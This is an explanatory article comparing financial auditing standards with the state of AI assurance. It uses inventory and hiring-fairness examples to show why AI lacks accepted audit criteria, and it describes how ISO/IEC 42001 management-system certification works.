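# Why AI has no accepted audit standard, and how management-system certification and technical benchmarking diverge

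## What accounting and auditing standards do in finance

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about the accounts a company's managers have prepared, then gives a written opinion that investors and lenders can use. Accountants call the wider practice assurance, in which an independent party uses evidence to reach a conclusion about a claim that other people want to rely on. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) make similar claims, such as that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates or that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. But outsiders have no accepted rules to check these claims against and no accepted method for checking them.

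Finance is the usual model for the audit standards that AI lacks. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats it as the obvious comparison. The comparison is often reduced to a call for an audit standard "like GAAP", which confuses accounting standards with auditing standards, two sets of rules that serve different purposes.

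### Rules for the accounts and rules for the auditor

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the US rules that companies follow to measure and present their finances. Auditing standards apply to the auditor and cover how to plan the work, what evidence to gather and how to report. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes GAAP. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation, writes the standards for auditing companies subject to US securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees both boards.

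If a company's balance sheet lists $400,000 of goods in a warehouse, GAAP determines whether the company should record them at the price it paid or at some other value. Auditing standards govern how the auditor finds out whether the goods exist. Under PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the US rule on auditing inventories, an auditor ordinarily has to be present when a company establishes its stock by counting it. The auditor must make or watch at least some physical counts, and cannot just check the ledgers instead.

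An auditor needs an accounting rule to judge the $400,000, no matter how accurately they count the boxes, and even the best rule would protect nobody if the boxes were empty.

### How the US system arose

Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 in response to the stock market crash of 1929. These acts introduced the first requirements for public companies to report their finances and have them audited. The 1934 Act also created the SEC and gave it the power to prescribe how companies prepare their accounts. In practice, the SEC relied on private bodies that the accounting profession had designated to set those rules (SEC, 2003).

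The profession also wrote its own rules for auditors. In 1939, Time's *After McKesson's* described the work of certified accountants as "virtually unregulated by law". A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had prompted the article. The company's accounts included about $10 million of nonexistent inventory and overstated what customers owed by more than $8 million. In *Case 1*, Henselmann and Hofmann put the fictitious items at more than a fifth of the assets the company reported for the end of 1937.

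The auditors had followed the accepted practice of the day. Before 1939, auditors generally did not attend stock counts. They accepted written statements about the inventory and argued that they had no expertise in identifying or measuring goods. The SEC ordered hearings in December 1938, and its *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarised the 501-page report that followed. The profession also responded, with a committee explaining in *Statements on Auditing Procedure* that an auditor could properly attend the stocktaking, observe the methods and ask for test checks. AS 2510 continues that practice. The PCAOB says the standard's provisions are among the oldest in its rulebook, and its staff are drafting a proposal to revise them.

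On the accounting side, the SEC formally recognised FASB's pronouncements as "authoritative" in 1973, the year of FASB's formation. The arrangement took its present legal form after the collapse of Enron and other companies in the early 2000s, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 108 of the Act contains tests that a standard setter must meet before the SEC may recognise its principles as "generally accepted":

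- It must be a private entity, with trustees who serve the public interest. Most of the trustees must have had no association with a public accounting firm during the previous two years.
- Its funding must come through the Act's own mechanism, a fee on companies that issue securities.
- It must have procedures for dealing promptly, by majority vote, with new accounting problems.
- It must consider the need to keep its standards current, and how far international convergence is necessary or appropriate.

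In April 2003 the SEC found that FASB and its parent foundation met the criteria for an accounting standard setter. Companies that file accounts with the SEC must therefore follow FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise. The SEC kept the power to set accounting rules itself, though it reported that it had rarely declined to accept a FASB standard. It still relied on the 2003 finding when it reviewed FASB's fee for 2025. "Generally accepted" therefore describes a legal status as well as a consensus among accountants. A regulator grants that status to a particular body's standards and can withdraw it.

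Sarbanes-Oxley changed the position of auditors more sharply by creating the PCAOB to enforce rules for public company audits. Such enforcement hardly existed in 1938. The board registers the accounting firms that do these audits, sets standards for their work, inspects them, and investigates and punishes misconduct. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget.

NTIA judges the whole structure to have been relatively effective, though it acknowledges critics and gives no figures. But the structure is not secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill that would have cut off the PCAOB's funding and moved its duties to the SEC, as Bramwell explained in *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. The board survived, but it then reduced its 2026 budget to $362.1 million and planned to shrink its staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit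 Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

### One assurance engagement, from claim to conclusion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes a general standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), for checking claims about matters such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. It excludes audits and reviews of historical financial information, which have their own standards. AI systems fall within its scope almost by definition, as Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. The standard also has the clearest vocabulary available for describing what an AI audit would need.

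For example, a distributor of water pumps might borrow from a bank against its stock and state that it held 10,000 saleable pumps on 31 December. Under the loan agreement, the bank may demand early repayment if the stock is below 9,500. The ordinary auditing standards would cover the pumps' dollar value on the balance sheet, because that is historical financial information. The claim about the number of pumps falls under ISAE 3000, which distinguishes five roles.

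| Role | What the party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The distributor |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and so produces the claim | The distributor's stock team |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner | The distributor |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and issues the conclusion | An outside accounting firm |
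| Intended users | Make decisions using the claim | The bank |

One organisation can hold several roles, as the distributor does here. But the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. The distributor also pays for its own examination. This is common, and is one reason the ethical code behind ISAE 3000 deals at length with fees, financial interests and long association with a client. The roles could be assigned differently for AI. In one arrangement Brown sketches, a developer is the responsible party, a specialist technical firm does the measuring, and a regulator both commissions the work and uses the report.

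The IAASB calls the pumps themselves the underlying subject matter. The statement "10,000 saleable pumps" is the subject matter information, the result of measuring the pumps against criteria. The practitioner's conclusion is about that result. A misstatement is a difference between the result and what a proper measurement would have given.

Criteria define what a number measures, and without them the number has no fixed meaning. A distributor counting its saleable pumps, for example, has to decide whether to include pumps that were returned and repaired, or pumps that a customer has bought but not yet collected. Suppose its written rule is to count a pump if it is in the warehouse at the close of business, belongs to the distributor and is in sealed original packaging. If that rule produces a count of 10,000, a rule that also admitted 600 repaired pumps would produce 10,600, and each count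 would be correct under its own rule.

Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make a decision, here whether the stock covers the loan. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change that decision, so a rule that omitted ownership would fail. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent answers when different practitioners apply them in similar circumstances. A rule that let the distributor pick its best day of the month would not be neutral. The bank must be able to understand the result. Vague expectations, such as "a healthy level of stock", do not qualify as suitable criteria. The criteria must also be available to the bank.

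If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the practitioner must normally decline to treat the job as an assurance engagement. But if suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the practitioner can report on that aspect alone, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject.

Criteria are "established" if a law prescribes them or a recognised expert body issues them after a transparent process. A practitioner may presume that established criteria are suitable if they meet the users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. GAAP supplies established criteria for company accounts. The distributor's counting rule is not established, so the practitioner has to assess its suitability afresh and would like the bank to acknowledge that the rule serves the bank's purposes. According to Brown, most criteria in AI audits are also created for the particular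 audit, so each practitioner has to make that assessment again.

**Materiality.** No count of a large warehouse is exact, so the practitioner needs to know what size of error would matter. Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that users make from the information. The loan agreement makes this unusually easy to judge, because an overstatement of more than 500 pumps would mean that the true stock was below the 9,500 floor. An overstatement of 100 would not affect the bank's decision. The practitioner therefore sets materiality at 500 pumps, but may plan the work around a lower figure, perhaps 350, because small errors add up.

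The same idea governs the audit of accounts, where it also depends on the reader. At $40 a pump, 500 pumps come to $20,000. An investor in a distributor with annual profits of $5 million might well ignore that sum, but the bank could not. Even a shortage of 40 pumps could be material if a manager had deliberately concealed it.

The standard requires the practitioner to gather evidence that is "sufficient" in quantity and "appropriate" in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. What the practitioner sees directly is generally more reliable than what staff report. Suppose a warehouse's records list 200 storage bays with 50 pumps in each. The practitioner counts the pumps in 40 randomly chosen bays and finds 1,970 instead of the expected 2,000. This 1.5% shortage suggests that about 150 pumps are missing across the whole warehouse. The practitioner then checks the sales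 records and finds that 120 pumps still in the building already belong to customers. The records therefore overstate the stock by an estimated 270 pumps, and the best estimate of the true stock is 9,730.

The practitioner still has to judge whether 270 is far enough below 500, because the 150 is projected from a fifth of the bays and the real shortage could be larger. If the missing pumps all came from two or three bays, counting more bays would be sensible.

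**Conclusion.** If the evidence supports the distributor's statement, the practitioner reports that in its opinion the statement is fairly stated "in all material respects". Had the sample contained only 1,900 pumps, the projected shortage would have been 500 and the total overstatement 620. The distributor could then correct its figure. If it refused, the practitioner would have to accept the statement "except for" the overstatement (a qualified conclusion) or reject it (an adverse conclusion). If the distributor had locked half the warehouse, the practitioner might have to decline to give any conclusion (a disclaimer), or withdraw where the law allows.

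### Levels and kinds of engagement

All this describes reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that ISAE 3000 allows. The practitioner reduces the risk of approving a materially wrong statement to an acceptably low level, though almost never to zero, and states the conclusion positively.

Limited assurance takes less work. The practitioner might interview the warehouse manager, count the pumps in a few bays and check that 7,000 pumps at the start of the year, plus 15,000 purchased, minus 12,000 sold, gives 10,000. The practitioner then states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. They must disclose in the report that the level of assurance is substantially lower and summarise the work so that readers can judge it.

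Under limited assurance, materiality is still 500 pumps, because the bank's needs have not changed. Criteria too poor for reasonable assurance are also too poor for limited assurance, so an auditor who lacks suitable criteria for a claim about an AI system cannot solve the problem by offering limited assurance instead.

The pump example is also an attestation engagement, because someone other than the practitioner did the measuring and the practitioner checked the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. If the bank had hired the firm to count the pumps, the engagement would be direct, even if the distributor later signed a statement adopting the firm's figure. The firm would not be independent of the figure it produced, but it would still be independent of the distributor and the bank. An outside firm does attestation work when an AI developer asks it to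 verify the developer's own published test results, and direct work when it runs the tests itself and reports a conclusion against suitable criteria.

### Which half AI lacks

Arguably, AI already has the auditing standards it needs. Brown, who writes for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, holds that ISAE 3000 and the professional rules around it settle how an independent practitioner should behave, gather evidence and report. On this view, AI mainly lacks criteria to audit against, and people who design new rules for auditor independence or report structure are wasting effort. This seems right for auditors' general conduct.

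But general rules of conduct were not enough at McKesson & Robbins, where the auditors had no specific, accepted procedure that would have sent them into the warehouse. AI auditing has no settled counterpart to AS 2510. Brown lists questions that such a rule would have to answer, including how many outputs make a sufficient sample when the same system can respond differently from one run to the next, and what counts as a material misstatement about probabilistic behaviour. Inventory rules can assume that a pump counted on Monday is still one pump on Tuesday. AI therefore lacks counterparts to both accounting and auditing standards, though the auditing standards are nearer to completion.

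Companies and regulators use three partial substitutes for an accepted AI audit standard. Management-system certification, chiefly to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, examines an organisation's policies, roles, processes and records for handling AI. Benchmarks give a model or system a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. Audits required by law examine the duties set out in that law. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, auditors check very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. Most of the requirements, however, have concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies.

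## Why there are no accepted criteria for how an AI system behaves

Companies often describe the AI systems they sell as safe, fair or accurate. A practitioner who agrees to check such a description needs criteria, and ISAE 3000 rules out vague ones. In Brown's example, an auditor cannot check the claim that "the system is fair" but can check whether selection rates for different demographic groups stay within a tolerance set by a named standard. Most claims about AI behaviour have no generally accepted standard of this kind.

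### The five tests applied to "safe", "fair" and "accurate"

Criteria are relevant if they help users make a decision, and accuracy often doesn't. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a tool that tells every patient they are healthy is 98% accurate but useless to a doctor. The doctor needs to know what share of the sick patients the tool finds, which here is zero. Other users need different measures. Richard Jackson, who leads work on AI in EY's assurance practice, points out in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that booking a holiday and performing heart surgery call for very different tolerances for error. The IAASB accepts that criteria may suit one engagement but not another, but this makes it hard to write a general rule for accuracy.

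The main difficulty in defining "safe" is listing everything the definition must cover. A developer might count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests sent in English as single messages. That count would omit requests in other languages, requests that unfold over a long conversation, and anything the chatbot does with tools such as an email account. Any of these omissions could change a customer's decision, and it is hard to know when the list is complete. Researchers who study AI audits differ even in which parts of a system they examine. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the audit literature, found that only 67.2% of the articles explicitly discussed the model.

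Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, proposes a top-level claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". One auditor might accept one serious failure in 10,000 uses, while another might accept only one in a million. The framework calls for a structured case to support the claim, which helps, but somebody still has to set the threshold. Auditors can also disagree about whether a system is "fair", even when they work with exact numbers, as the hiring example below shows.

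Neutrality depends partly on who chooses the criteria. Where suitable criteria are lacking, the US and Canadian accountancy bodies, AICPA and CPA Canada, suggest that the responsible party or the engaging party could select them, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that a vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, and that this later helps determine the criteria. She calls the process "scope negotiation". A vendor could accurately calculate five measures of fairness and present only the one it passes. Under ISAE 3000, specially designed criteria are unsuitable if they mislead users, so the practitioner should object, but would have no accepted list of measures to cite.

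People understand "safe" and "fair" in different ways. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper by an accountancy body and a large accounting firm, warns that terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" are ambiguous unless defined more precisely. It cites British guidance that identifies six main types of explanation. It adds that vague and subjective criteria may sometimes make assurance difficult to provide. Precise wording removes the ambiguity but can be hard to understand. "The equal opportunity difference is 0.00" has one meaning, but few job applicants or personnel managers could explain it.

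A narrow claim can pass all five tests. For example, a vendor might state that between January and June its tool selected women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. A practitioner could report on that claim, but an employer who wanted to know whether the tool was fair would still have to decide whether the ratio of selection rates was the right measure.

### One set of hiring results, two opposite findings

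An imaginary AI system screens 800 job applicants from two groups of equal size, with these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 110 | 55 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 35 |
| Overall selection rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 55% | 55% |
| Selection rate among the unqualified | 5% | 11.7% |
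| Share of those selected who are qualified | 91.7% | 61.1% |

One auditor applies the four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. Under this rule, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 22.5 to 30, or 0.75, so the auditor reports a failure.

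Another auditor asks whether qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups. The usual measure is the equal opportunity difference, which subtracts one group's selection rate among qualified applicants from the other's. Both auditors calculated correctly from the same data, but this one reports no difference because the rate is 55% in both groups.

The findings differ because half of group A is qualified but only a quarter of group B. A group's overall selection rate combines the rates for its qualified and unqualified members, in proportion to their numbers:

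- Group A: (0.50 × 55%) + (0.50 × 5%) = 30%
- Group B: (0.25 × 55%) + (0.75 × 11.7%) = 22.5%

A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires unqualified applicants in both groups to have the same chance of selection. In the example, group B's unqualified applicants have a better chance than group A's. The company could correct this by selecting only 5% of them, or 15 people instead of 35. But group B's overall selection rate would then fall to 17.5%, and the four-fifths ratio would drop from 0.75 to 0.58.

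More careful work would not remove this conflict. If a system selects qualified applicants at rate *t* and unqualified applicants at rate *f* in both groups, the gap between the groups' overall selection rates is (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference between their shares of qualified applicants. In the corrected example, that is (0.55 − 0.05) × (0.50 − 0.25), or 12.5 percentage points. The gap closes only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants or the system selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

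Researchers call the general result the fairness impossibility theorem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes how it affects hiring systems with parts from several vendors. A résumé reader, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off may each meet a different fairness measure, yet the combined system may still discriminate.

A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). The developer denied that the tool was biased, arguing that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups.

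The reassuring 55% in the hiring example also depends on someone's judgment of who is qualified. If that judgment came from managers who had underrated group B for years, the second auditor's finding would reflect their error. The four-fifths rule doesn't use such a judgment, so auditors can't use it to tell a biased tool from a difference between the two applicant pools.

The law does little to settle which measure to use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* reports that, as of April 2026, the EU's AI Act required companies to detect bias without specifying a measure, and Colorado required reasonable care without defining it. New York City's bias-audit law does require a comparison of selection rates, but *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that a poor result triggers no action. The paper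 also describes a measure its auditors added, which uses census data to show clients how close they are to hiring a representative workforce. Group B might do well on that measure, because it makes up 90 of the 210 people selected (43%) and could easily be a smaller share of the local population.

### Established criteria and criteria for one engagement

A practitioner can normally presume that established criteria such as GAAP are suitable. The IAASB also lists criteria from less authoritative sources, including those taken from scholarly publications, sold as products or designed for a single engagement. Most AI criteria come from such sources. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, presents a matrix in which each row names a property to test and defines several levels of maturity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that practitioners check whether a system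 has kept to its own mandate, a criterion that would differ for every system.

Even when a criterion has an official origin, the company being audited may be the one that chose it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how the hiring-software company pymetrics took its test for discriminatory effects, the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a 1978 US government document. The company checked each model against the rule before delivery. Auditors could then ask whether pymetrics had implemented the test correctly, but pymetrics itself had decided that fairness meant passing it.

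The official source may not stay in force either. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the same guidelines.

Standard setters have found it easier to write rules for some other new subjects. In early 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed standards for assurance on sustainability information, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections*. The AICPA also already has criteria for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. A stablecoin issuer's central claim is about a sum of money: that it holds enough assets to redeem its tokens. Claims about AI systems vary much more with how the systems are used, and ACCA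 and EY suggest that the technology may advance faster than the standards for measuring it.

Germany is a partial exception. Its Institute of Public Auditors has a standard for auditing AI systems, and the current version dates from March 2023. It provides for reasonable assurance and covers the adequacy and effectiveness of what the auditor examines. But these audits are voluntary, and the standard applies mainly in Germany.

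Without established criteria, buyers cannot easily compare reports. One vendor might get a clean report on selection rates while its competitor gets one on equal opportunity. An employer with both reports would not know which tool did better on either measure. If users have agreed to special criteria instead, ISAE 3000 requires a warning in the report that the results may not suit other purposes, but that warning does not help the employer choose a tool.

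### Money, matching records and a closing date

Financial auditors also have a common unit. Overcounted pumps, an unpaid invoice and an overvalued building can all be measured in dollars, so the auditor can add up the errors and compare the total with the year's profit. AI auditors have no common unit for errors such as a system rejecting a qualified applicant, or a chatbot inventing a court case or disclosing a home address.

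Practitioners can manage without accepted criteria, but they have to rely more on judgement. The IAASB gives the example of a hospital emergency department with four criteria, including the speed and quality of its services. If the department meets three and narrowly misses the fourth, the practitioner must judge whether it gives value for money as a whole. A practitioner assessing an AI system would often have to choose the criteria as well.

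Auditors can also check financial records against one another. If a distributor claims that a customer owes it $900, the customer should have a record of the debt, and the payment should eventually appear on a bank statement. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) explains that evidence from different sources is less susceptible to error or manipulation than evidence from a single source. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do audit work, human auditors reviewing the agents' work found cases where an agent had checked receivables against a report the client had prepared instead of a bank statement.

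The auditor of a hiring system may have to rely on the employer's or vendor's own log of decisions, because usually no outsider holds a matching copy. No record shows how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job, so the number of "qualified" applicants is partly a guess.

Accounts describe a past date or a completed period. The distributor's stock on 31 December is the same even if the auditor arrives in February. But an AI developer may replace its model in the meantime, leaving test results for a product that customers no longer use. Even if the model isn't replaced, its results can drift, which ACCA and EY say can make an assessment outdated and misleading. The AICPA and CPA Canada paper suggests that a report could cover a defined period, perhaps six months or a year. Readers would then know which dates the report covers, but the system could still behave differently in March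 and in May.

### Evidence and materiality when outputs vary

An AI system's output can vary even when its task stays the same. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which concerns deliberate attempts to make such systems fail, lists many causes, including random sampling, the phrasing of the prompt, the model version, the order of retrieved documents and the contents of the system's memory. The paper treats one anomalous output as weak evidence unless the violation is severe and the route to it is clear. Repeated failures under controlled conditions are stronger evidence, even if the system does not fail every time.

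Testers and auditors should record the test conditions, the number of trials and how often each failure occurred, but auditors have no accepted rule for how many trials are enough.

A developer can also truthfully say that a system can do a task while a customer truthfully says that it is unreliable. *FinancialAuditBench* measures reliability across eight independent runs. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is only 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

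Materiality has a similar problem. A developer might claim that its chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to no more than one in 1,000 hazardous requests. A single dangerous answer would not make this claim a misstatement, but a true rate above one in 1,000 would. If the true rate were 1.2 in 1,000 and the chatbot received 10 million such requests a year, it would give 2,000 more dangerous answers than the claim allows. Whether that excess is material depends on the harm. Users might tolerate it if the answers concerned risky ways to clean an oven, but not if they explained how to make a nerve agent.

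In an example in ISAE 3000, the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%. The practitioner may need to do more work because the result is so close to the limit. The practitioner can only make this judgement if somebody has already set a limit. For most claims about AI behaviour, nobody with recognised authority has set one.

The hiring example is close to its limit too. Group B would meet the four-fifths rule with 96 selections instead of 90. If the system's choices vary slightly, a second run on the same applications could select six more people from group B and turn a failure into a pass. The auditor would then have to decide whether the rule applies to the run that decided people's applications, to the average of many runs or to the worst one. Rejected applicants have good reason to care about the run that decided their applications, while a company considering buying the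 system might care more about the average.

### The comparison with accounting estimates

Financial accounts also depend on judgement. Companies have to estimate how many customers will fail to pay and how long a machine will last, and experts disagree about the answers. Under ISAE 3000, evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive".

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* argues that auditors can already do useful work. It describes audit criteria as "not fixed or universal" and advises auditors to adapt them to each system. For an imaginary loan-scoring system, it suggests comparing approval rates across demographic groups and rerunning old applications to check whether the results stay the same. It acknowledges that adaptable criteria can make audits inconsistent, and recommends using recognised frameworks and being open about how auditors choose their criteria.

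The objection is right that judgement alone does not make a subject unauditable, but accounting has a body that decides which estimation methods a company may use. US banks used to record a loan loss only once it had probably already occurred. In 2016 FASB adopted a rule that requires lenders to estimate the losses they expect over the whole life of a loan. The two methods can produce quite different profits from the same loans, and people still argue about which is better. But a US bank that follows GAAP must use the method FASB chose, so its auditor does not have to decide which is better, although the two may disagree about the forecast.

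The two auditors in the hiring example disagree about the method. Compact suggests a test that compares approval rates, which would favour the first auditor, but its advice to tailor the criteria could equally justify the second's choice. A standard setter would need the authority to say which measure companies must report and what difference is acceptable, but it would not have to prove that the measure captures the true meaning of fairness.

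### Obstacles that better criteria would leave in place

Even with agreed criteria, auditors would face practical difficulties. Verma and colleagues, who draw heavily on a review by Li and Goel, group the obstacles to AI auditing as technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory. The technical obstacles include complex, opaque models and huge training datasets that are collected for quantity over quality and represent local and social contexts poorly.

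Auditors also face organisational obstacles. Many developers keep incomplete documentation and logs, partly because they work on several projects at once and regard the paperwork as optional. Data from outside vendors may be poorly labelled. Some companies may also cite trade secrets to deny auditors access to their models and data.

Verma and colleagues cite interviews with 35 auditors, which found that many tools exist but do not adequately support accountability in practice. Auditors also lack common metrics and training. Laws tend to state abstract principles, some of which can conflict, such as openness with security and intellectual property. External audits are compulsory only for certain systems, and independent auditors have little legal protection if a company sues them. There are also no rules on conflicts of interest or on rotating audit firms.

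Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to assess. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, after malicious users interacted with it. A test just before launch would have revealed little about how it behaved a day later. Most current chatbots run on proprietary large language models. Outside auditors generally cannot see the training data for these models, and the providers control auditors' access to the models themselves.

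A company acting alone can do more about some of these obstacles than others. Although it cannot settle which measure of fairness everyone should use, it can improve its documentation, keep proper logs and decide who is responsible for them. Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 concentrate on this kind of work.

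## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Any organisation can hire an outside firm to audit its management system against the standard, and it receives a certificate if it passes. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic all have certificates, according to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, who calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark".

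Certification auditors examine the organisation. At the pump distributor, they would check whether it had a written procedure for counting stock, trained its staff to follow it and investigated discrepancies, but they would not have to count the pumps themselves.

### The requirements

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The table applies these clauses to the imaginary vendor of the hiring tool that screened 800 applicants.

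| Clause | Subject | What the vendor might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context and scope | A document that includes the hiring tool in the system but leaves out the vendor's payroll software |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy from top management, and a named person who reports to them on the system |
| 6 | Planning | Risk criteria, methods for assessing risks and impacts, and objectives |
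| 7 | Support | Training records for the staff who test the tool |
| 8 | Operation | Completed risk and impact assessments |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Records of failures, their causes and the corrections |

Much of the work specific to AI comes under Clause 6. ISO/IEC (2023) requires the vendor to set criteria for acceptable risk and compare each risk with those criteria. Suppose the vendor decides that a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 is unacceptable. Its tool scored 0.75, so the vendor must choose a response and the controls needed to carry it out. Designated managers must approve this plan and accept the remaining risk.

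A competitor with identical results could choose the equal opportunity difference as its criterion. It would find a difference of zero, and therefore no unacceptable risk, and both companies could meet the standard. The standard does require a company to design its risk assessments to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, and to consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. An auditor could object if the vendor ignored its own limit or switched measures whenever one looked bad. But the standard sets no limit for selection rates, so the auditor would have no official figure to compare with the vendor's choice.

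The vendor also needs a process for assessing how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. This AI system impact assessment has to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone the tool ranks low without reading their applications. The vendor can use the findings in its risk assessment.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The controls cover areas such as staff roles, data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. ISO/IEC defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

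A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls its risks call for, checks them against the annex in case it has missed any, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. A company that only buys AI systems might leave out controls on developing them, while a robot maker might add some of its own.

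### From application to renewal

The hiring vendor first defines the scope, which could be one product or the whole company, then applies to a certification body, the firm that will audit it. The certification body must ask whether the vendor intends to withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that information to do an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead until the vendor and the certification body agree on access.

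The first-stage audit mainly checks readiness. The auditors read the scope, policy, statement of applicability and main procedures, and tell the vendor about gaps that could cause trouble later.

In the second-stage audit, auditors check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They might pick five of the year's twelve software releases, ask for the risk assessment behind each, and interview the manager who can stop a release. An unmet requirement is a nonconformity. One missing assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, which the vendor could normally address with a plan to correct it. If the vendor had never assessed any risks, the nonconformity would be major, and the certification body would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant certification.

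A vendor whose tool has a poor monthly ratio, such as 0.75, may still conform if it has recorded the problem, looked for the cause and started to fix it. A vendor that had never carried out an internal audit would fail the requirement for internal audits even if its tool scored a comfortable 0.95.

The certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online guide to the process, auditors always test Clauses 9 and 10 and anything that has changed. They pay special attention to AI systems the company has added since the second-stage audit. A serious incident can prompt an extra audit. To keep the certificate beyond three years, the company has to pass a recertification audit.

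### Rules for the auditors

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. They work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. One year of AI experience is not much, but the team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and have the skills to cover the client's kind of AI. Team leaders must normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so in 2025, so three information-security audits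 count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication.

Other rules protect the auditors' independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend particular solutions. It may not outsource the work. A binding annex governs how long the audit must take, since clients pay for the audit and could otherwise shop around for a quick one.

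Accreditation bodies, in turn, check the certification bodies' competence, impartiality and procedures, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, accredits Bureau Veritas. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

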